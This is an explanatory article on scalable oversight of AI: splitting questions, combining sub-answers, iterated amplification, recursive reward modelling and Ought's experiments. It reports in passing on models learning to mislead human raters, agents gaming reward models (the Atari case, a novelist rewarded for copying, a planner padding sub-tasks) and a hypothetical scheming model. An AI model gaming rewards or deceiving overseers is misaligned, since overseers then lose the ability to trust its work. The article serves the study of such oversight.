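# Combining the answers to sub-questions for human oversight of AI

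## Splitting a hard question and combining the answers

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into supervising AI systems on tasks people cannot judge unaided. In one approach, decomposition, a person or a model splits a hard question into sub-questions, people or weaker models answer those, and a combining step turns the answers into an answer to the original question. The combining step always follows some rule, even if the rule is only that someone reads the answers and decides. Different rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same answers.

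Such methods are needed because developers rely on human judgment to train and check language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Human raters also do much of the checking of finished models. Both training and checking work only to the extent that raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the goal as supervision that stays reliable once models reach roughly human-level performance and know things their supervisors do not.

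Raters already struggle with hard questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave paid raters 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three raters got 62.5% of the items right, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The team deliberately chose hard material, keeping only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

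Another worry is that training on the approval of fallible raters teaches models to fool them, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first looked. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training with a general-purpose reward model raised human evaluators' error rate from 40.8% to 48.2% on questions about stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model did not see the story. After they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

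The volume of AI output is a separate problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Software can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language, but it can't check a long policy report or a medical recommendation this way.

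### Question trees

Decomposition splits a hard question into sub-questions in the hope that people can judge them. The main question sits at the top of a question tree, and each question's sub-questions sit below it. The leaf questions, at the bottom, are those that someone answers without splitting them further. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) applies the idea to checking a group statement that an AI system has distilled from a thousand people's opinions. The splitting continues until it reaches a task that a person could reliably oversee.

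*Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the example of summarising a book by summarising its chapters, pages and paragraphs. It describes a good split as one that lets workers do the pieces independently and lets someone combine the results into a coherent whole. These requirements are in tension because a worker who sees only chapter three cannot know that a minor character will turn out to be the murderer, and whoever combines the summaries cannot restore a detail the worker left out.

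At every level of the tree above the leaves, a person, a model or a fixed formula can combine the answers. In iterated amplification, a model learns to combine answers by imitating a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out that some sub-questions will still require judgements on which experts disagree. Splitting remains useful as long as people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole. They leave open whether this holds for research on making advanced AI safe.

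### The same answers under four rules

Suppose a family is deciding whether to rent a flat and splits the decision into four sub-questions. A friend views the flat and answers them. The table shows the friend's answers and two sets of weights the family might give them.

| Sub-question | Answer | Weight, tight budget | Weight, child with asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rent affordable? | Yes | 4 | 2 |
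| Is the commute under 45 minutes? | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Is it quiet at night? | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is it free of damp? | No | 3 | 6 |
| Total weight of the yes answers | | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

If all four conditions must hold, the family turns the flat down. If the majority of the answers decides, the family takes it, by three to one. A weighted sum with a pass mark of 6 gives a yes under the first set of weights and a no under the second. Under free judgement, a parent reads the four answers, remembers that the landlord has promised in writing to mend the gutter that causes the damp, and decides to take the flat.

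The three fixed rules are close relatives. Write xᵢ = 1 for a yes to sub-question i and xᵢ = 0 for a no, give each sub-question a weight wᵢ, and say yes to the whole if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t,

where t is the pass mark. With four weights of 1, a pass mark of 4 means that all must hold, and a pass mark of 3 means a majority. So the choice among these rules is a choice of numbers, and whoever picks the numbers makes a good part of the decision before any answers come in. Free judgement has no such formula. It can take in the gutter, which nobody thought to ask about. It can also disregard all four answers.

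Psychologists have for decades compared combining information with a formula, called mechanical judgement, with combining it in one's head, called holistic judgement, mostly in hiring and university admissions. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* stresses that the two methods differ in how they combine information and can use the same information. For example, an interviewer's subjective score can go into a formula like any test result. In the meta-analysis *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found that holistic judgement was consistently and substantially worse than a formula at predicting outcomes such as job performance and grades.

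That is a reason to be wary of free judgement in question trees too, but the finding only partly applies. An employer can tune the weights after seeing how a recruit did. When nobody can check the answer to a question, there is no later result to use for tuning the weights.

When several people answer every sub-question, the order in which their answers are combined also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates this with a court case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. A defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge believes both premises. A second believes only that the contract forbade the action, and a third believes only that the defendant did it. Each premise therefore has two votes out of three, so a court that votes on the premises and derives the verdict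 from them finds the defendant liable. But two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable, so a court that votes directly on the verdict finds the opposite, even though no judge has reasoned badly.

Cleverer voting does not remove the difficulty. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, for a rich enough set of connected propositions, only a dictatorship, in which one person's judgements always prevail, meets four modest-looking conditions:

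- It accepts any consistent set of individual judgements.
- It always returns a complete and consistent group judgement.
- It settles each proposition only by what people think of that proposition.
- It respects unanimity.

A question tree that computes the main answer from votes on its sub-questions does not meet the third condition. Its answers stay consistent, but the main answer is sometimes one that most of the voters reject.

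### Three standards for a combined answer

Whether such a verdict is a failure depends on the standard, and the literature uses at least three that are easily confused. Under one, a combined answer is faithful to human judgement if it matches what a person would conclude given enough time, information and help. This standard matters most for oversight and is the hardest to measure, because a person with all three is seldom available.

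How much authority to give human judgement is also an open question. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of this method treat human judgements as defining what is correct. The paper instead models the person as a checker who can make mistakes, and its guarantees depend on how often those mistakes occur.

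It is also unclear whose judgement to use. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 among experts on one factor, boundaries. A value this far below 1 means that the scores depend mostly on who gave them rather than on the response being scored. The usual remedy is to average the scores, but this produces a label that matches no expert's actual judgement. The same problem arises in the court case.

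A different standard is whether the final answer depends on the sub-answers. Researchers call this faithful reasoning, though the name can mislead, because reasoning can be faithful in this sense and still reach a conclusion no careful person would accept. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fall short. It is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. If a parent disliked the street on arrival and then writes "no, because of the damp", the explanation may be incomplete because it omits the street, and unsound because the damp did not affect the decision.

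In one example from earlier work, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never cited gender. Luo and colleagues observe that splitting the question does not automatically prevent this, because a hidden influence can also affect the answer to a sub-question. For example, gender could still influence the model's answer if it were asked separately which applicant seems more caring.

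Most experiments measure correctness on questions with known answers, as a stand-in for both of these things. Bowman and colleagues explain the reasoning through sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. In their own trial, the team replaced the experts with an answer key. Participants who could question the model got 75.4% of specialised exam questions right, compared with 57.2% for participants working alone and 65.6% for the model at its best.

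An answer key makes the measurement easy and clear, but it limits the experiment to questions that someone has already settled, and the hard cases have no settled answers. Participants in this trial also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People overseeing questions that humans can't check would not get that feedback.

Choosing a reasoning method by accuracy alone can favor one whose answers depend less on the stated reasons. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method in which the model answers each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. Step-by-step reasoning was more accurate (86.0% against 81.8%). But when the researchers planted mistakes in the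 reasoning, the final answer changed much more often with the separated sub-questions (33.6 against 9.6 on their measure).

### How errors add up

A large tree gives errors many places to enter. Take the strictest case, in which the whole answer is right only if all n sub-answers are right. If each sub-answer is right with probability p and the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

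P(whole answer right) = pⁿ.

With 100 sub-answers at 99% each, that comes to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy of each sub-answer | 10 sub-answers | 100 sub-answers | 1,000 sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a question is split into a tree with 100 leaves, each leaf answer has to be right about 999 times in 1,000 for the final answer to be right 90% of the time. Few human raters are that accurate on interesting questions.

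Some of the calculation's assumptions can make the method look less reliable than it is. The formula assumes that one wrong sub-answer makes the final answer wrong, but many trees can still give the right answer after a mistake. If the friend was wrong about the noise, the flat's score under the first set of weights drops from 7 to 6 and still passes. The formula also assumes that nobody catches an error before it reaches the top of the tree. Asking each sub-question several times and taking a vote can raise p. Other assumptions make the method look more reliable than it is. The formula assumes that the split left out no question that mattered and that the combining step never goes wrong. If combining happens at 20 points in the tree and works 99% of the time at each, with errors again independent, the 37% falls to about 30%.

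The most doubtful assumption is that errors in the sub-answers are independent. Without it, if 100 sub-answers are each 99% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. It is 0 in the unusual case where there is always exactly one error, and 99% if the errors always occur together. Real errors tend to occur together. For example, a single sign error led to the withdrawal of three OpenAI manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that the other two relied on.

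When errors clump together, a long chain of answers is more likely to be free of them, but one answer is less likely to make up for a mistake in another. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, against 0.41 between those of humans and models, so a second model was a poorer safeguard than a human committee. Bowman and colleagues pooled their participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities that each person gave, a rule that suits independent errors. On the exam questions where the pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time. All the participants had consulted the same model, which probably explains part of the gap, though overconfidence alone would also produce one.

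Bowkis and colleagues describe a hypothetical high-stakes case in which ten research papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Together the papers look like strong evidence if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than one paper if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, even though each is correct on its own terms. A rule for combining such evidence would have to use probabilities and account for how the papers' errors overlap. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing oversight method does this satisfactorily.

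## Iterated amplification: learning how a person combines answers

In iterated amplification, a person first combines the answers using their own judgement, without a written rule, and models learn to imitate that judgement. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network.

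### The training loop

The method starts with a person, H, and a model, X. H receives a question and asks X a sub-question that would help answer it. X answers, H asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues call the two working together Amplify(X). X is then trained to give Amplify(X)'s answers on its own.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can already answer, and X learns the harder answers too. At every stage H and X together do a little better than X alone, so X can learn from their joint answers.

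Training takes far more questions than a person could answer, so a second model, H', learns to stand in for H. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help. The software saves a transcript of each, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), which holds the question, every sub-question with its answer, and H's final answer.
2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict what H does: which sub-question H asks next, and what H concludes from the sub-answers.
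3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers.

H' is therefore a learned combining step. It should need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to split a question and put the answers together. But its training has to continue as long as X is changing, because H' has to predict how H reacts to X's answers, which are gibberish early on and sensible later.

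After training, the developers keep X and discard the question tree. X then answers questions directly, possibly by a very different procedure from the one H used. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. But it also leaves an overseer with no sub-answers to inspect. Someone who doubts X's answer can put the question to Amplify(X), but that shows how H would answer it with X's help, which may not be how X did.

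### Two designs for a transit system

Iterated amplification has no reward function, the formula or model that most reinforcement learning needs to score what the system does. Christiano and colleagues write that its objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of X", where X is the system being trained. Their example is a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system.

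The city could train a model to imitate people's verdicts on such designs, but those verdicts may be far from the best ones. It could instead train a model on how transit systems turn out, but each new result takes ten years. With iterated amplification, H asks copies of X which design is more useful, which costs less and what risks each one carries. H then makes value judgements about how to compare the benefits and which risks are acceptable. The hope is that X learns to make these judgements while it learns the facts.

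Suppose the sub-answers are that design A costs less and carries more passengers, while design B reaches two poor districts that A misses. Two overseers agree on all the facts, but one chooses A and the other chooses B. A model trained on the first overseer's answers will tend to favour designs like A. Choosing the overseer therefore has the same effect as choosing the weights did for the family looking at a flat, except that here the weights aren't listed in a table for anyone to read.

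Value judgements also appear lower in the tree. In the full version of the example, the question about cost leads to one about trading immediate costs against distant ones, which leads to one about how much people care about the future for its own sake. Research into comparable projects cannot answer that last question. Christiano and colleagues also expect X to help combine answers eventually, and some of the value judgements would then come from a model that had learned them in earlier rounds of training.

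Splitting the question does not have to be efficient for this to work. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from Amplify(X). This argument is good for skill but less convincing for values. An overseer may weigh cost against fairness slightly differently from how they would on reflection. Those judgments also become training data, and there is no outside measure to show the difference.

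### A worked example

The experiments used much simpler questions. In one task the model had to work out powers of a permutation. A permutation is a rule that shuffles a set of items, so that each item goes to one place and no two go to the same place. Here is one for the numbers 1 to 8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

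Write σᵏ(x) for the number you reach by starting at x and applying the rule k times. H uses two facts to split such questions:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

The first says that applying the k-th power twice gives the 2k-th power. The second adds one more step for odd powers.

To answer "What is σ¹³(1)?", H splits the 13 applications of σ into 6, 6 and 1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 4. H then asks for σ⁶(4), and X answers 7. Finally, H looks up σ(7) in the table and gets 2. Applying σ thirteen times by hand gives the same result.

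X can answer the questions about sixth powers because H answered them earlier in training by asking for third powers. H can find third powers without help, using three look-ups in the table. So X learns third powers first, then sixth powers, then thirteenth powers.

H combines the answers here by using one in the next question, so H could not have written both sub-questions in advance. This also means that a mistake in the first answer carries through to the final one. If X had returned 5 instead of 4 at the first step, H would have asked for σ⁶(5), received the correct reply 1, looked up σ(1) and answered 4, with no visible sign of the mistake.

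### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues ran five tasks of this kind, with up to 64 items each. H was a hand-written program in all of them.

| Task | How H combines the answers | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Find a power of a permutation | Feeds the first answer into the second question | 7,000 |
| Work out a variable defined in terms of other variables | Gets the values of the two variables it depends on, then looks up the result | 6,000 |
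| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Splits the pattern in two and adds the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the label shared by a connected group of points | Finds a point closer to the labelled one and passes on its label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Finds the next point on the route and adds 1 to the distance from there | 24,000 |

X learned all five, at worst modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. But iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because it had to produce each training answer itself by running H' and X several times.

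The two counts measure different things, because a labelled example gives only the right answer, while a call to H shows one step of a working method. The program also splits questions of the same kind in a regular way, which makes it easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, but argue that learning to split a problem will usually remain easier than learning to solve it outright.

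H can also return "?" instead of guessing when the sub-answers are inconsistent or inconclusive. In the network task, for example, H asks X for the next point on the route and checks that this point is directly connected to the start. If it isn't, H returns "?". This stops some errors from moving up the tree, but a point still passes the check if it is connected to the start and lies on a longer route. The permutation rule has no such check.

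Accuracy fell as questions got deeper, where depth is the number of times a question has to be split before H can answer without X. At any given depth, Amplify(X) was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level easier, because Amplify(X) needs several correct answers from X to produce one correct answer. X was less accurate than Amplify(X) at the same depth because it was imitating Amplify(X).

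If each question needs two answers from the level below, and X independently adds a new error 1% of the time at every level, then X is right 99% of the time at the first level, about 97% at the second and 93% at the third. By the fifth level, where the permutation task reaches powers from 32 to 63, it is right only 73% of the time. X did much better in the experiment, partly because training continued, and each improvement on easy questions led to better training on hard ones.

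Because H was a program, the experiment did not test whether people can split real problems into useful parts, or whether a model could learn the messier way they would do it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and the research organisation Ought later studied the first question with human participants. The experiment also did not involve value judgements like those in the transit example. Adding two sums has one right result, so H' did not have to learn anyone's priorities. The team showed that training can succeed without an external reward when the combining rule is correct and consistent.

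A later replication tested a less reliable H by deliberately making the overseer give wrong answers, using a tiny model and easy versions of the tasks. X became more reliable than the Amplify(X) that was teaching it, probably because scattered mistakes follow no pattern, so a model that learns the general pattern leaves out many of them. If the overseer always made the same mistake, X would probably learn it as part of the pattern. The researcher reported that most of the other results either confirmed what was already known or were spoiled by errors in the set-up, and left the field before finishing a planned version with reinforcement learning.

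### Humans consulting HCH

To ask whether the method could be trusted in principle, researchers imagine that X imitates perfectly. Amplify(X) is then a person who can consult perfect imitations of a person, who can consult further imitations, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, where X already gives the same answers as Amplify(X), so further training changes nothing. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

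HCH is one way to define precisely what a person would conclude given enough time, information and help. It differs from one person thinking for a very long time because each person in the tree sees one question, thinks briefly and passes on an answer, and nobody holds the whole problem in mind. Small differences in how people understand a word can build up as answers pass through the tree.

Hubinger argues that the safety of HCH depends heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow. They might be hired workers who answer each question as they think best, or workers who follow a long manual written by a safety team. With a manual, the rules for combining answers come mainly from the safety team, and the workers' own judgement matters less. The manual could prevent some errors, but only of the kinds its writers foresaw.

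Some problems may also be beyond HCH itself, because they need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce by dividing up the work. A model that imitates the tree wouldn't solve them either. Hubinger says that for the approach to succeed, people must always be able to break a task they cannot do into easier ones. He adds that this has to hold only for the people who supply the training data, who could be carefully chosen and trained.

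### Combining evaluations instead of answers

Recursive reward modelling is a closely related method that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a month after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. They treat it as a form of iterated amplification in which people combine evaluations of a piece of work. A first AI agent learns a simple task from a user's feedback. It then helps the user judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. The method depends on work being easier to judge than to do.

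Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user combines these reports into one evaluation, and a reward model learns to predict such evaluations. The writing agent then trains to get the highest score it can from the reward model.

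Errors in the combining step matter more here than they do with imitation. If nobody thinks to check whether the novel is original, a book copied from a good author would score very well for its coherent plot, clean spelling and fine prose, and training would push the novelist towards copying. A model that only imitates the combined answers would learn to leave out the same check, but its training would not reward it for finding and exploiting the omission. This difference may not last, since Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to train X on a learned reward too.

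Leike and colleagues therefore say the list of things to evaluate must be exhaustive. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for what is missing, or correcting the list later using real-world results. They also show how far a score can differ from what it is supposed to measure. In an earlier experiment with Atari games, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

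They consider it an important open question whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. If the errors stay within bounds, the argument for safety works like a proof by induction: the first agent is aligned, and each agent helps produce an aligned successor, so all of them are aligned. But the proof fails if each step only nearly preserves alignment, because small losses add up.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

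In both proposals, a person is in charge of combining the answers, at least at first. In the slides *Towards Scalable Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Mai objects that relying on people to split difficult tasks is a strong assumption and very expensive. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose having an AI planner split the tasks and combine the answers. A second AI, which has roughly human ability and is regularly retrained on people's current values, solves each sub-task and judges the solution.

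The plan depends on what they call part-to-complete generalisation, which means that if the solutions to the sub-tasks are aligned with human values, the planner will learn to build aligned wholes from them. To illustrate how this can fail, they describe an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group. The agent does each of its three sub-tasks properly: asking a person which restaurants they like, finding a restaurant that appears on everyone's list, and booking a table.

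In the good version, the agent asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like and books it. In the bad version, it books every restaurant that anyone mentions before looking for one they have in common. With four diners who each name three restaurants, that could mean twelve bookings instead of one. Someone who judged the three sub-tasks separately would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the order the agent did them in.

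The planner's proposed reward might not penalize this. It adds the scores for the sub-tasks to a score from an automatic checker, which tests whether the complete solution is correct. If the checker tests only whether the group has a table somewhere they all like, the bad version passes, since that restaurant is among the ones booked. The sum also isn't adjusted for the number of sub-tasks, so a planner could get a higher reward by splitting a task into more of them.

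Mai and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- Developers could restrict how the planner may combine solutions. In the restaurant example, the bad program has one loop inside another, so a ban on nested loops would rule it out. It would not rule out a single loop that books each diner's first choice.
- The planner could aim for sub-tasks that are about as hard as a human-level judge can handle. If the sub-tasks are too simple, more of the difficult logic moves into the combining step, where nobody checks it.
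- The planner could summarise the complete solution for the judge. This is the only one of the three that puts the whole in front of someone, but the judge then depends on the summary to mention the eleven extra bookings.

The paper is a plan and reports no experiments. The team suggests a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts judge only the parts of a risky expert task. The project that grew out of the paper, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, aims to use reinforcement learning to train the planner to produce sub-tasks that a weaker model can handle and that lead to a correct final answer. The project's listed outputs are the paper and a talk, and Mai's slides still list designing a benchmark and implementing the method as next steps.

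### Training the splitter

Other teams have since trained models to split problems, though they measured whether the results were correct, not whether they matched anyone's values. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to split problems and solve them using the sub-answers. The model beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 8.6% on competition-level problems when each model had one attempt, and by 6.3% when each had 32. But on problems with a known answer, a method can score well even if its sub-questions would make little sense to a person.

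*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In its experiments, one model, the decomposer, sets an intermediate goal, and another, the solver, writes a short program to reach it. For instance, a program can turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The first intermediate goal is the list after the subtraction, [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].

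The team trained one decomposer only to imitate reference goals taken from known solutions. They trained another to imitate those goals too, but also rewarded it when its own goals made it easier for the solver to find the right program. The imitation-only decomposer matched the reference goals more often, but the solver did worse with its suggestions, some of which were close to the reference yet impossible to reach. The best way to split a problem therefore depends on the solver, which fits the case for training the decomposer instead of relying on human examples.

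But when Zenkner and colleagues removed the reference goals and trained on the reward alone, the decomposer collapsed into producing degenerate goals that the solver could still work with on the training data, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. This was a single run on small programming puzzles, but the reference goals kept the splits meaningful. On questions that people cannot answer themselves, somebody would have to supply an equivalent.

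Research on supervising advanced AI has spread to other methods. The web page *ai safety* summarises a draft review prompted by the scarcity of work on iterated amplification since 2018–2019, although the review places several prominent approaches of 2024 in the same family. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes improving oversight mainly through debate. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are hard to decompose. It leaves the question whole and divides the supervision by field of expertise, so that a specialist who cannot identify the right answer can still rule out a wrong one.

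## Ought's experiments with people who see only one part

Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, studied how people split up hard problems, where Christiano and colleagues had used a program.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can do hard thinking as many small tasks, even if each worker sees little of the whole. Ought's web page *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. Alone, you would probably fail. Now suppose you can pass tasks to 100 copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers at once, and that each copy has 100 copies too. That makes 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, more than a full-time employee does in a year, though nobody spends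 more than 15 minutes. The question is what such a group could do, and what it could not do however many layers you added.

Stuhlmüller (2018), in a talk also titled *Factored Cognition*, described a practical version. Each person gets a workspace with one question, where they can take notes, ask sub-questions or reply. Other people answer the sub-questions, seeing only what each one includes. A question can include a pointer, which is a link to something too long to paste in, so a person can ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car without copying out the novel.

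A tree like this can run any algorithm, because people can carry out the steps of a program without knowing what it is for. If it fails on a problem, that is because people with 15 minutes each could not come up with the right program. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a maths textbook. A student who gets that far has picked up habits of thought from solving many easier problems. The workers would have to replace those habits with something written down, and he said it wasn't entirely clear to him how.

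Ought wanted models to eventually learn the workers' jobs from records of people thinking in small, explicit steps. It started with people because in 2018 Stuhlmüller did not expect models to take over general question-answering any time soon, and Ought had already struggled to predict people's considered judgements with machine learning. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, says the aim was to learn whether iterated amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

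### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay game with puzzles from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical programming problems and checks answers automatically. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player, who had seen none of this, then took over. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

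The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, on each problem, so many chains stopped at a point where a lone programmer might not have finished either. Ought had no comparison group of people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

The longest chain ran to 41 players, or nearly seven hours, and still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that was hard to find in the ten minutes each player had. A relay has no separate combining step. Each player continues the work so far, and the last version is the answer, so a mistake stays in until somebody notices it.

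At each handover, players mostly lost their sense of where things stood. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players started labelling their notes so that others would know what to skip, and on at least one problem they spent several turns just tidying up. On a problem called Prize Strings, though, players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer in three attempts.

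The relay tested handovers from one person to the next, and everyone could read everything. Ought's next experiment separated the participants and used a fixed rule to combine their answers.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) described this experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false, and argued for the claim in both cases, using sub-claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

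The judges never saw the review. Some saw a single sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the sub-claims were true.

At least four judges rated each step, and Ought compared a chosen percentile of their ratings with a pass mark. For example, if four judges give ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the pass mark is 50%. The main claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought preferred rejecting true claims to accepting false ones.

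The main analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, though Ought does not say how many people made the judgements. The table shows the results with the settings that worked best for each version. The first two rows include two extra claims.

| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
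| One step of an argument with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so people who saw only fragments could tell some good arguments from bad ones. But Ought chose the percentiles and pass marks after seeing the data. When it used the median rating and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy on the arguments with sub-claims dropped to 55%. Adding the layer of sub-claims made no clear difference, even though some judges of those arguments saw more text.

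The best setting for the arguments with sub-claims was the 1st percentile with a pass mark of 23%. The 1st percentile of seven or eight ratings is practically the lowest one, so one very sceptical judge could make a whole argument fail, even though each argument received about 32 judgements. This suited the data because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims, including false ones, so averaging their ratings would have let more false claims through. However, 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Even good judging can produce that result. If each step of a sound argument passes 81% of the time, independently of the others, a four-step argument passes only about 43% of the time.

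### Where the verdicts went wrong

To study the mistakes, Ought used an intermediate setting, the 25th percentile with a pass mark of 50%. This setting accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as an insult to immature people in their twenties. Elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a rebuttal of 200 characters. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, the problem looks like this:

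P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only q can reason perfectly well and still get it wrong. More judges with the same quotation wouldn't help much.

In another case, the fault was in the step that combined the sub-claims. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the sub-claims connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges missed the gap. The second expert could see it but could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and a quotation could not state that the argument left something out. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

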